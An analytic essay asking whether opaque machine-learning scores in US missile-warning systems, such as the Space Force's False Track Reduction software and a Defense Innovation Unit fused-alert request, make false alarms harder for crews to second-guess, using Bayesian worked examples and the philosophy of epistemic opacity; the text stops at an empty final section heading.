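# Are opaque machine-learning assessments harder to second-guess than sensor displays?

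## What warning operators see, and what a learned classifier would show them

Missile warning means detecting a missile launch and telling a government while it can still act. The United States uses satellites, which detect the infrared heat of a rocket engine, and large ground radars, which detect the missile itself later in its flight. Computers process the signals from both, military crews check the results, and commanders decide whether an attack is under way. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents. A government that believed a false warning might fire its own missiles within that time and start a nuclear war.

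Crews have caught false warnings, including the American computer alarms of 1980 and the Soviet satellite alarm that Stanislav Petrov reported as false in 1983. They did it by second-guessing the machine, which means checking its output against other evidence and being ready to reject that output. Many analysts now fear that learned classifiers, which the US military has begun to order, will make this harder. These programs sort objects or events into categories using rules fitted to examples rather than written by hand. A learned classifier can combine dozens of measurements from several sensors into a fused score, which is a single number or label. The score can be opaque, meaning that the person who receives it cannot tell which evidence produced it or how the program weighed that evidence.

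Whether opacity makes an assessment harder to second-guess depends partly on how much the operator could already see, which varies a good deal along the chain from sensor to commander.

### From a flare to a voice conference

The infrared satellites belong mainly to the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). Its predecessor, the Defense Support Program, first flew in 1970, and the Space Force moved the program's last two satellites to a graveyard orbit in September 2026, according to Albon's *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (2026). A SBIRS sensor measures infrared energy over the part of the Earth it faces. Rocket plumes show up brightly, but so do forest fires, volcanic eruptions and sunlight glinting off high cloud. Operators choose where some of the sensors point, so some evidence is missing even at this stage. Before Iran fired ballistic missiles at American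 forces in Iraq in January 2020, crews had arranged the staring sensors, which stay fixed on one area, to cover the region, according to C4ISRNET's *How the Space Force foiled an Iranian missile attack* (2021).

The data come down to a control station at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, where the 2nd Space Warning Squadron processes, assesses and validates them under Space Operations Command's directive *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022). This crew works about as close to the underlying data (the sensor returns, images, tracks or readings from which a computer works out an assessment) as anybody in the warning chain. A few others also have access. The 11th Space Warning Squadron, on the same base, combines infrared data from military and intelligence satellites. Defense Daily's *Space Systems Command Delivers Cybersecurity, Additional Capabilities To Missile Tracking Center* describes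 a center inside the control station that turns infrared data into near-real-time products for warning operators. In 2016 the Air Force also opened SBIRS data to outside developers at a laboratory in Boulder, according to *Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS) to supply infrared data for developers* (2016), but they could not help a commander who has only ten minutes to decide.

The fullest public description of the next step, detection, comes from a 2011 US Strategic Command instruction, which the Nautilus Institute obtained in redacted form in 2018 and Hayes examined in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (2026). Parts of it may be out of date. The instruction defines detection as picking out a launch, or a nuclear explosion, from a background of aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Computers do this with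 thresholds that engineers set in advance, as Saltini, Mishra and Reiner explain in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (2025), and a signal below the threshold never becomes an event. A low threshold catches fainter missiles but also lets in more glare. The instruction treats that trade-off as adjustable and says the potential for false reports "can never be eliminated".

A single hot spot isn't enough to identify a missile, so a computer joins successive detections into a track, the presumed path of a single object. It discards detections that it can't join to others and replaces the appearance of each hot spot with a position, a speed and a direction. Joining detections is partly guesswork, because unrelated glints can line up by chance. An operator at Buckley could in principle check a doubtful track against the underlying detections, but someone who receives only the track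 could not.

C4ISRNET's account of the 2020 attack gives a rare idea of what a crew sees at the next stage, classification. The sensors registered the flare of the Iranian missiles much as they would a space launch. Operators could see the missile's threat class and where it was heading, but no siren sounded and no red light flashed. Present-day systems assign threat classes using rules that people wrote, then pass them to human operators for validation, according to Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*. The Strategic Command instruction then calls for "discrimination", which means using information such as location and compass heading to separate launches that could threaten the United States, its forces or its allies from launches that could not.

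The squadron sends a notification of who, what, when and where, but not the flare data itself. The notification enters the Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment system, the network that ties warning sensors to command centers. Some of what the system discards is harmless to lose. The same message travels over a fast link and over a slower one built to survive an attack, and a processor deletes the second copy. The system's algorithms are more consequential. Saltini and colleagues describe them as bringing all the feeds together and characterizing the threat. This fused assessment predates modern machine learning. A warning crew at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian headquarters, then correlates the event with other sources and recommends a judgment. The crew can compare reports from different sensors, but it presumably has to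 ask Buckley what the flare looked like.

Officers discuss serious events in a voice conference. The instruction provides for a National Event conference and a National Threat conference, and NORAD's commander validates the warning and passes it to both governments. By this point the infrared picture has been reduced to a few spoken sentences, and nearly all of its detail is lost. But officers in the conference can also send questions back down the chain to a crew that looked at the detections and can say whether they seemed odd. The commander's ability to second-guess the warning depends more on having such a crew than on the commander's own screen.

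Radar returns are processed in much the same way. The receiver records echoes, and the computer keeps those that stand out from the noise, joins them into tracks, and compares the tracks with the list of known satellites. American warning radars can track thousands of orbital and ballistic objects, so this comparison removes most of what they detect. The computer can use the position and speed of whatever remains to work out where it will come down. The squadron that runs the radar is best placed to review the earlier stages. Some newer equipment also does more of the sorting. According to Combat Forces Command, the Space Force body that accepted the Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska for missile warning, that radar separates lethal from non-lethal objects in a crowded sky. The 2022 directive provided for crews to operate it remotely from California.

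### Why one kind of sensor is not enough

American officers want a strategic warning from two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical effects before they believe it, which is called dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect heat, and radars detect reflected radio waves. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket plume, but it returns no radar echo on a ballistic path. A satellite crossing a radar beam may resemble a warhead, but it has no burning engine for an infrared satellite to detect. If each kind of sensor produced a convincing false attack on one day in a thousand, for unrelated reasons, both would do so on the same day about once in a million days, or once in some 2,700 years.

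The calculation holds only if the errors occur "for unrelated reasons". Two infrared satellites that view the same cloud from different angles improve the estimate of where the heat is, and the Strategic Command instruction relies on such stereo coverage. But both satellites rely on the same physical effect, so they can make the same error. A fault in a computer that receives data from both the satellites and the radars would also invalidate the comparison, unless somebody checked each sensor separately.

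According to Space Operations Command's directive, the satellites' warning outputs cannot by themselves provide unambiguous strategic warning. Saltini and colleagues go further and write that in the United States an alert goes out only after at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Taken literally, that is hard to reconcile with the Strategic Command instruction, under which a sensor system or its operator can release a notification when noise merely resembles a launch. Probably a detection by one sensor is enough to start a discussion, and commanders want detections from two before they call it an attack.

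The standard is looser for short-range missiles aimed at troops in the field. Those missiles arrive so quickly that theater commanders have chosen what the instruction calls "assured" warning, in which crews put speed first and accept more false reports. Taking shelter unnecessarily does little harm. The same satellites provide both theater and strategic warning, so a program that suits theater warning could reach strategic warning crews even if no one designed it for them.

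### False Track Reduction

The Space Force has published more about False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning than about any other learned system. Anita McCorvey, who directed support for space sensors at the Space Force's Space Systems Command, proposed it with her team in an internal competition, and Northrop Grumman developed the software. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, put the project's budget at $5.4 million, including $3 million in prize money. The Space Force wanted the software because its personnel face so many false alarms. By Sodders's figures, they track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event.

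Those two figures imply five or six real events in an average month, though a single barrage would skew the average. They also imply a base rate, the share of everything flagged that is real, of about 1 in 1,200. The program uses dozens of features of each track, such as motion, speed and altitude, to classify it as real or false. In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, it cut false tracks by 80 percent and discarded no real event. At that rate, crews would still see about 1,300 events a month, of which about 1 in 240 would be real, so they would still have good reason to doubt any particular track.

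The strength of the "no real event discarded" result depends on how many real events the trial contained, which Sodders does not report. If the mix matched the monthly traffic, the 100,000 tracks included about 83 real events. Zero misses in 83 is compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence, with a true miss rate of up to about 3.5 percent. At that rate, the system would miss roughly two events a year. The developers may well have included a higher share of real launches in the trial, which would make the result stronger.

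It is unclear whether the program has entered service, been delayed or been cancelled. Sodders gave the second quarter of fiscal year 2025 (January to March 2025) as the target for operational acceptance. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, likewise reported that it would go into the SBIRS ground stations and start operational use in 2025. No public announcement of this has turned up. The 11th Space Warning Squadron accepted other new software for processing infrared data on September 23, 2025, but neither Space Operations Command's announcement nor Space Systems Command's mentions False Track Reduction. In November 2026, Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* still described it as software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 and that might help "if successful".

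The published accounts also differ on what happens to a track that the program rejects. Sodders wrote of reducing the false events "presented to operators", and quoted McCorvey's wish to "minimize what the operator has to read, evaluate and understand". Kane, in the official announcement of the prize, *Three innovative ideas win fast-track funding in SSC's inaugural Fight Tonight Competition*, compared the idea to a spam filter. These accounts suggest that rejected tracks disappear from the screen. But John Stengel, who directed the work at Northrop Grumman, told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the program would mark a track as unlikely to be a real missile and still show it to the operator, who would decide. The accounts may describe two designs, or the publicists and the engineer may have described the same design differently.

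The difference matters because operators cannot second-guess a track they never see. If the program mistook a real missile for a glint and hid the track, the crew would see an ordinary screen and have no reason to investigate. This mistake is most likely with a new kind of missile, since Stengel explained that developers must add each new foreign weapon to the training examples before the program can recognize it. A radar might still detect the missile later, which is another reason to keep the two sensors separate.

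If the program shows the track but labels it doubtful, the crew can check the program's judgment but keeps much of the workload, because it still has 6,500 events a month to look at. By the trial's figures, about 5,200 of those would be labeled doubtful, and the label would almost always be right, so the crew may soon stop checking it, with good reason. A compromise is to put rejected events in a folder that the crew can open and someone samples now and then, as e-mail programs do with spam. None of the public accounts mentions such a folder.

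A hidden mistake of this kind is a missed launch, whereas the classic fear is a false alarm. False Track Reduction seems mostly helpful against false alarms because it removes false tracks. The remaining worry is that any false tracks it lets through will now seem to the crew to have the machine's endorsement.

### A request for fused alerts in five seconds

A more ambitious project is at an earlier stage. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, invited companies to submit proposals by September 24 for software called the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes it as one of several efforts to bring AI into missile defense. The software is meant to combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, and classified intelligence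 reports into alerts that each carry a confidence score. New data should reach the display within 5 seconds of arrival, and preferably within 2. The alerts should work whether analysts approve each step, humans only supervise, or the workflow is fully automated.

Mishra and Reiner report that NORAD already has a similar program, Pathfinder, which draws on more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors to build a common picture. The new request stands out because the Defense Innovation Unit also asks for "transparent reasoning, confidence scoring, and data provenance", the last being a record of which data an output came from. Its writers had evidently heard the complaint about opacity. The request also requires the software to store several years of data for later analysis, so the underlying data would at least exist.

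Some of these wishes are in tension. The same request asks for patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone", and it is unclear what transparent reasoning about such a pattern would look like to an operator. The software must also cope with bursts of 5 gigabytes a minute, or over 400 megabytes in 5 seconds, which is far more than a person could read. The 5-second limit applies only to the machine's delay and doesn't restrict how long a person may take afterwards, but a buyer who wants alerts that fast presumably wants to act on them fast. The request does not define "transparent reasoning", and the definition affects whether an operator could check an alert. A list of the sensors that contributed to it would let the operator call up a radar track and compare, while a fluent paragraph in support of the score might not.

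### The argument and the objections to it

Fei Su, Wilfred Wan, Lora Saalman and Vladislav Chernavskikh of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute make the argument most directly in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025). They say that greater reliance on AI in warning may produce more false positives, and note that Petrov's alarm came from a system that was already partly automated. They argue that opacity makes this danger worse because it is difficult to understand how input data led to the system's conclusion. In their example, someone corrupts the data from which a system learned, which skews its outputs, and the error passes into a decision because the system is opaque.

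Concerns about human control lead others to a similar conclusion. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams doubts that "human control" has a clear meaning if leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or if events move so fast that they have no choice. Agahi warns that a program may detect a launch well but lack the political and military context needed to distinguish a threat from a test, and that officials may rely on it too much. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), participants at a Washington roundtable in February 2026 thought that using AI to combine early-warning sensor data might raise the risk of accidental error.

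The argument has three steps. People reject false alarms when they have something to compare them with. A learned classifier shows them a conclusion but not the material they would compare it with. They will therefore tend to accept the conclusion through automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. Each step is plausible, but none follows from the software's design alone, because the second depends on what else is on the screen and the third is a claim about how people behave.

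Agahi also points to uses that could make warnings easier to second-guess. A program could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or notice that a sensor's readings have the pattern of a malfunction. A crew with such a program beside its existing displays would have one more thing to compare, so the argument does not apply to that arrangement.

The most obvious objection is that the older displays were processed too, with thresholds, track-building and automated threat assessment between the operator and the raw signal long before anyone proposed a neural network. The usual reply is that people can inspect a hand-written rule. Mishra and Reiner write that security planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. That may be true, but their reference is a page by a software company, Gaine Technology,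 on the difference between deterministic and probabilistic programs, which is thin support for a claim about nuclear planners. And an operator on a night shift may not recall a rule that an engineer can read in an office. But the operator did have access to something earlier in the chain, or a colleague with access. Adding a learned classifier may lose little if that access remains, but replacing the earlier display could be a serious loss even if the new system used a simple, readable rule.

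Defenders of learned systems can also answer that explanation tools will restore operators' ability to check a model's output. These tools show why a model gave an output, using, for example, a heatmap over an image, a list of weighted features or a set of similar past cases. In its request, the Defense Innovation Unit more or less assumes that this can work. The standard is fairly demanding, since an explanation would need to look different when the output is wrong than when it is right, and an operator would need to notice the difference in the time available.

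Opacity may also make people trust a machine less. To support their concern about opacity, Su and colleagues cite Lu Chuanying, formerly of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, who argues that a lack of transparency in facilities such as nuclear control systems complicates decisions and adds to doubts about the system's decisions in an emergency. His argument does support that concern, but the behavior he describes is the opposite of over-reliance. An officer who defers to a machine accepts its output whether it is right or wrong, and so could believe a false alarm. Lu's doubts, taken far enough, lead to reflexive distrust, where the officer rejects the output whether it is right or wrong. That officer may dismiss a real attack, or ignore the machine and go by instinct.

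Both differ from appropriate reliance, which is accepting outputs that are right and rejecting outputs that are wrong. Studies have to measure the two separately. If a study reports only how often people agreed with a machine, readers cannot distinguish good judgment from habit. Measuring only responses to false alarms is also inadequate, because a crew that rejected every warning would have a perfect record on false alarms while rejecting all the correct warnings too.

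### Secrecy, complexity and lack of time

Opacity has at least three sources, which discussions of AI in warning tend to conflate. They call for different remedies, and only one of them, complexity, has much to do with machine learning.

Secrecy is the oldest source of opacity. Strategic Command redacted parts of its instruction before releasing it to the Nautilus Institute. Secrecy can also keep evidence from the people who use a system. A fused alert may draw on classified intelligence reports that some of its recipients are not cleared to read, and the Defense Innovation Unit asks for access controls because it expects several partners to share the software. Recipients without clearance cannot inspect the evidence, however simple the program is. An explanation tool would not help them, because a truthful explanation would have to name the source. Getting clearance would help, as would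 having a colleague who has it.

Most writers use "black box" to refer to a model's complexity. Nobody can hold dozens of features and their interactions in mind, let alone a deep neural network with hundreds of layers, even when every number is visible. Explanation tools address this source of opacity, and so would simpler models where they perform well enough.

Even an open system would be opaque in practice if operators lacked the time to inspect it. *Seconds matter*, Combat Forces Command's profile of a SBIRS operator who led a mission cell during Iran's large missile attack of October 2024, describes an environment "where seconds mattered". Under such pressure, an operator may never open the infrared detections, even if they are one click away. A panelist at the February 2026 roundtable thought that delay had a value of its own in a nuclear crisis, because slower human channels bring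 restraint.

A learned classifier may well give crews more time to assess each track. At 6,500 potential events a month, one arrives about every seven minutes. If the classifier removed four fifths of the false ones, one would arrive about every 33 minutes. A crew would then have nearly five times as long for each remaining track, and could use the extra time to examine the underlying detections, unless commanders cut the crew because of the lighter load.

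## What is lost when evidence is reduced to a score

Whether looking at the underlying detections helps a crew depends on whether the score already includes them. Detections left out of the score are fresh evidence and can overturn an alarm. But a crew that reweighs detections already in the score may end up further from the truth than a crew that leaves the score alone. When the score is opaque, the crew can't tell which detections it includes.

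### One alarm, worked through

Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often the evidence turns up when there is a launch, divided by how often it turns up when there is no launch. Evidence that is ten times as common with a launch as without one raises the odds of a launch tenfold.

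The 80 percent cut in the False Track Reduction trial would leave about 240 false tracks for each real event, so the odds that a track is real would be 1 to 240. If a classifier then sounded an alarm for 99 percent of real launches and 1 percent of false tracks, both hypothetical and fairly generous rates, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of 99. That would raise the odds to 99 to 240, or about a 29 percent probability of a real launch. Roughly seven alarms in ten would be false, even though the classifier is right 99 percent of the time on each kind of track. Without the 80 percent cut, only about 8 percent of alarms would be real launches.

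The classifier might display "99 percent" beside this alarm even when it is working properly. Engineers often train classifiers on roughly equal numbers of real and false examples, because real ones are otherwise too scarce to learn from. The 99 percent figure is correct for that even mix, but the correct figure for the mix that reaches the crew is 29 percent. A user who doesn't know the training mix can't convert one to the other.

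Suppose the crew then checks a second sensor, which detects 95 percent of real launches and wrongly reports a launch for 5 percent of false tracks. This time it reports no launch. That happens with 5 percent of real launches and 95 percent of false tracks, so the likelihood ratio is 1 to 19. If the second sensor's errors are independent of the classifier's, and the score does not already include this result, the probability of a real launch falls from 29 percent to about 2 percent. If the score already includes it, the probability stays at 29 percent. The same arithmetic applies when the second sensor reports a launch.

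| Second sensor | Score leaves it out | Score already includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Shows nothing | 2% | 29% |
| Reports a launch | 89% | 29% |

An operator who can't see what went into the score can't tell which column applies. After a silence, the midpoint between the two columns is about 16 percent, which is wrong in both cases.

The right-hand column assumes a score that reflects what the second sensor showed on this track. A plain alarm light is cruder because, even if it draws on both sensors, it lights up both for tracks the second sensor saw and for tracks it missed. Its 29 percent is an average over the two groups. Silence from the second sensor would therefore still lower the figure somewhat, though probably by much less than the left-hand column suggests.

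A real launch is also not necessarily an attack. The Space Force's figures imply about 65 real events a year, and none so far has been a nuclear attack on the United States. Some are missiles fired in wars elsewhere. McCorvey, quoted by Sodders, gave Ukraine and the war between Israel and Hamas as examples of events that the system must handle. So even when a crew is certain of a launch, an attack is still very unlikely. Those odds change mostly with other evidence, such as the missile's course, the number of missiles and relations between governments. Petrov made this sort of judgment when he remarked, as Sankaran (2019) quotes him in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, that people don't start a war with only five missiles. A faulty sensor is quite likely to report a salvo of five, but an attacking superpower is very unlikely to launch so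 few.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The table's top row shows how double counting could lead a crew to dismiss a real launch. The bottom row is closer to the classic fear of believing a false alarm. A crew sees an alarm, finds a matching radar track, and counts the track as separate evidence, even though it is the reason the alarm sounded. Despite checking the machine conscientiously, the crew puts the probability of a launch at 89 percent instead of 29 percent.

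Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of this mistake, which they call correlation neglect, in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*. They define the marginal value of a machine's signal as how much better a person could do with the signal and their own information than with their own information alone. For an ideal reasoner, this value is never negative. A real person loses some of the gain by combining the two badly. If the loss exceeds the marginal value, the person decides worse with the machine's help than without it, even though the signal contains real information.

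In the model, the outcome depends on overlap, the share of the machine's information that the person already has. When overlap is low, the person does better with the machine, even if they ignore the overlap. When it is moderate, a weak machine does harm, and it is better to withhold its output until it improves. When overlap is high, showing the person the machine's output is never the best option, and either the person or the machine should decide alone. Amin and colleagues also find that overlap stays about the same as the machine gets more capable, if it draws on a fixed pool of sources.

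That last result is a problem for missile warning, where the pool of information is nearly fixed. The classifier and the crew rely on the same few satellites and radars, so overlap is presumably high, and a better classifier would not reduce it. But the model assumes that people always treat the machine's signal as independent of their own. Amin and colleagues cite experiments in which people did this, but people may do it less when they can see the overlap. A crew that knew the score included the radar data could avoid counting that data twice. Better still, the software could show separate scores for the infrared and radar data, which the crew could then combine once. The record of data sources that the Defense Innovation Unit wants with each alert would help, even if nobody could explain how the classifier weighed them.

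### How much a score can keep

A theorem called the data-processing inequality sets a limit on any summary. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. If a program computes a score from some data and nothing else, then

information the score gives about the launch ≤ information the data give about the launch

The theorem holds because anyone who has the data can compute the score, and so can do at least as well as someone who has only the score. It applies equally to a machine-learning assessment, a hand-written threshold, a radar track and an officer's summary over the telephone.

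A score can keep all the relevant information in the data it summarizes, a possibility that critics of opaque scores tend to overlook. To estimate how often a bent coin lands heads, for example, it is enough to know that it did so 620 times in 1,000 tosses. The order of the heads and tails adds nothing. Statisticians call such a summary sufficient. If a score were sufficient for deciding whether a launch is real, consulting the underlying data as well could not improve the decision.

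But a summary is sufficient only for a particular question and under certain assumptions. If somebody suspects that the person tossing the coin is cheating, the order may matter a great deal. Something similar can happen with a fused score. Two tracks might both score 29 percent. The first has a very strong infrared signal, with a likelihood ratio of 1,881, but the radar shows nothing. The second has a weak infrared signal, with a ratio of about 5, but the radar reports a launch. The combined ratio is 99 in both cases, so a crew judging whether the launch is real loses nothing by seeing only the score.

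Then a technician reports that the infrared sensor is faulty and its readings are worthless. Without them, the probability that the first track is real drops to about 1 in 4,600, while the second drops only to about 7 percent. A crew that had seen only the two identical scores couldn't tell which track was now much less likely to be real, but a crew that could see what went into the scores could. Underlying data are therefore most valuable when somebody learns something that the score's designers didn't plan for, which is likely to be the case when faulty equipment causes a false alarm.

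Researchers can measure whether a given score is sufficient in ordinary use. Guo, Wu, Hullman and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do it in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*. They start from decisions already made by a person or a program, and calculate the best results an ideal reasoner could get from those decisions alone. Then they add another signal, such as a sensor reading, and calculate again. The improvement is the value the signal adds to the decisions. A small improvement means either that the signal is useless or that the decisions already reflect it.

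One chest X-ray study compared five image models with radiologists' written reports, using blood tests as the ground truth. Every model added information that the reports lacked, and vice versa. Neither the models nor the reports had captured everything, though the radiologists may also have known things about the patients that the images didn't show.

In their second demonstration, on detecting faked videos, people made poor use of the information they had. The model's predictions contained about 65 percent of the information that an ideal reasoner could have extracted from the videos' labeled features, the people's judgments and the model's predictions combined. People's decisions contained about 15 percent before they saw the model's predictions and about 30 percent afterward. They would have reached 65 percent by copying the model. The data-processing inequality applies to ideal reasoners,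 so it does not guarantee that a crew would do better with more information on the screen.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether it helps to choose a model for the information it adds to what people already have. They asked 421 people to guess the prices of 12 houses each and then revise their guesses after seeing a model's prediction. Two of the six facts about each house had meaningless labels, so people could hardly use them. One model used all six facts and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first model's inputs to make the two about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3 and 14.5 percent. The six-fact model reduced people's errors by 6.2 percentage points and the four-fact model by 6.0. The gap widened to 6.9 against 5.3 when a display highlighted the features that supplied information people had lacked. Highlighting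 appears to have slightly hindered people who used the four-fact model. Because the researchers designed the task so that people lacked some information, the result shows that the idea can work but not how often it would.

A warning center could apply the same method to its own logs, since crews judge thousands of tracks a month and usually learn the truth. The analysis would show whether infrared images still improve on False Track Reduction's labels. It couldn't value unrecorded evidence, which would usually include a telephone call to a colleague. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), an earlier paper on the approach, acknowledges that the method accounts only for interactions between observed signals. *ComplLLM* (2026) extends the approach to written material by training a language model to point out useful signals that were overlooked in a decision. If centers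 transcribed their calls, this might one day allow the analysis to include some of them.

### When person and machine make the same mistake

A human check is most useful when the person and the machine fail on different cases. Suppose the operator looks at the infrared image behind each alarm. Like the second sensor, the operator accepts 95 percent of real launches and 5 percent of all false tracks. If the operator's errors are independent of the classifier's, both accept only 1 false track in 2,000, and the operator's agreement raises the probability of a real launch from 29 percent to 89 percent.

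Now suppose that half of the glints that fool the classifier also fool the operator, because they really do look like missiles. The operator still accepts only 5 percent of false tracks overall. But 1 false track in 200 now fools both, ten times as many as before, and the operator's agreement raises the probability only to 44 percent. A correlation of only about 0.2 between the two sets of errors is enough to weaken the operator's check this much. If every glint that fools the classifier also fools the operator, the operator's agreement adds no support.

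The operator and the classifier may make the same errors for several reasons. Both use the same image, and both may have learned from the same archive of past launches. An operator who sees the score first may also look at the image with that score in mind. The classifier can also share errors with the filter that runs before it. The 240 false tracks per real launch in the worked example had already passed that filter, so they are probably harder than average, and a classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary false tracks might well flag more of these. In that case even 29 percent is too high.

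Access to underlying data is therefore a weaker safeguard than it may seem if the data come from the same sensor as the score. A blurry infrared image can help an operator who spots something the classifier missed, but a radar can help even an operator who doesn't, because it works by different physics.

### The broken leg

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a good reason to overrule a formula. A sociologist's equation predicts with 90 percent probability that a professor will go to the movies tonight, based on his age, academic field and personality. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg, so a sensible person would abandon the equation's prediction.

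Meehl's broken-leg case is persuasive because the injury is easy to verify, nearly settles the question, and obviously isn't in the equation. A technician's report of a faulty sensor has much the same features, but an operator's sense that a track looks odd usually doesn't. Petrov had both kinds of reasons. Sankaran quotes him describing "a funny feeling in my gut" as well as his argument about the five missiles. The argument is closer to Meehl's case, but it was much less conclusive than a broken leg because he could not rule out a small first salvo.

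Opacity mainly makes it harder to check the requirement that the fact be missing from the formula. Anyone can see that an equation with three variables leaves out the state of the professor's leg. An operator facing a score that combines dozens of features can't easily tell whether it already reflects the weather over the launch site or a known fault in one satellite. The operator therefore risks either counting such a fact twice by overriding the score or ignoring it by accepting the score. A list of the model's inputs would settle many such cases, and would be far easier to provide than an explanation of how the model reached its score.

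Meehl used the broken leg to illustrate an exception. He thought people saw such exceptions far too often, and later research has mostly supported him. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, combined studies of human health and behavior that compared experts' judgments with formulas. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies. Guo and colleagues cite a newer meta-analysis which found that teams of people and AI systems do worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

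Overruling a formula that answers yes or no improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right, and experiments suggest that people often fall short of that. Suppose the formula is wrong in 5 cases out of 100, and an expert overrules it in 12. Even if the expert catches all 5 errors, the other 7 overrides replace correct answers with wrong ones. Anyone who overrules such a formula more than twice as often as it errs will make the final answers less accurate, however skilled they are.

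This research doesn't apply directly to warning, because it counts correct answers, and in warning one kind of error is much worse than the other. In the worked example, 71 percent of alarms are false, so a crew that rejected every alarm would be right more often than one that accepted every alarm, but it would miss every attack. The research does apply to estimating the probability of an attack. A crew that changes a well-tested 29 percent to 2 percent or 89 percent on a hunch will probably make the estimate worse. Before moving that far, it should have a decisive fact that the model lacks, as in the broken-leg case.

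### The dispute over opacity and reliability

Philosophers have argued about whether it is reasonable to believe a result that nobody can trace. They usually start with a definition by Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the steps that matter to whether its result is justified. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them ever to know those steps. Durán and Formanek, in *Grounds for trust* (2019), redefine a process as opaque to someone who cannot justify some of its steps, usually because the process is too long or there is too little time.

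Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens describe a dermatologist and an AI system that reach different diagnoses with about equal confidence, a case summarized by Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*. If the disagreement were with a colleague, the dermatologist could ask for reasons and find out who had overlooked something. The AI system gives no reasons, so the dermatologist can't tell how much weight its diagnosis deserves. Grote and Berens suggest that deferring would seem reasonable, since the system probably learned from several experts' opinions. Pozzi and colleagues therefore treat them as defenders of deference. This seems a little unfair, because Grote and Berens's more important point is that the dermatologist has no good basis for deciding whether to defer.

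Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, replies that medicine has always relied on methods doctors can't fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and their judgments often rest on associations they can't put into words. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* quotes him as saying that the opacity of machine learning is "not radically different from routine aspects of medical decision-making." He thinks a system should be judged by careful testing on the task people will use it for.

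Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, turn a similar thought into a theory, computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They take four signs of reliability from Durán and Formanek:

- checks of the program against known solutions and experimental data
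- tests of whether its results survive changes in the model's assumptions
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use
- the judgment of experts

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning more generally.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation tools can't do what their supporters want. If a second program produces a heatmap to explain the first, the user needs a reason to believe that the heatmap reflects what the first program did. Without one, the user has the same problem with the second program. They accept that such tools may contribute to reliability alongside other evidence.

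This argument has some force against explanation tools, but it mostly doesn't apply to second-guessing. A radar track is evidence about whether there is a missile, and an operator can use it without knowing anything about how a classifier reached its score. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that doctors can often verify an algorithm's outcome even when they can't explain how the algorithm reached it. So someone could accept their whole theory and still insist on separate sensor displays.

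London's comparison with human judgment has a weak point too. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* accepts that a radiologist's expertise is opaque, but observes that colleagues can question the radiologist and hold them to account. Likewise, the crew at Buckley may not be able to explain exactly why a flare looked wrong, but it can say whether the flare moved or whether another satellite saw it. Those answers help because they add evidence that the first report left out, and a classifier with a searchable record of its inputs could supply some of them.

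A good track record also doesn't settle what to do. In an example from Durán and Jongsma, a reliable algorithm calculates that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Doctors who trust the score entirely can still disagree about the safest response. Some give antibiotics at once, while others wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Likewise, commanders who agreed that an alarm had a 29 percent chance of being real might still disagree about whether to disperse their bombers.

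According to Pozzi and colleagues, the medical ethicists Kempt and Nagel have proposed that a doctor who disagrees with an AI system should consult a second doctor. Pozzi and colleagues object that the doctor and the machine may both be wrong, or each partly right. Another problem is that the rule applies only when person and machine disagree, so it doesn't prompt a second opinion when the same glint has fooled both, which is the case that matters most for a false alarm.

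### A record of an event that has never happened

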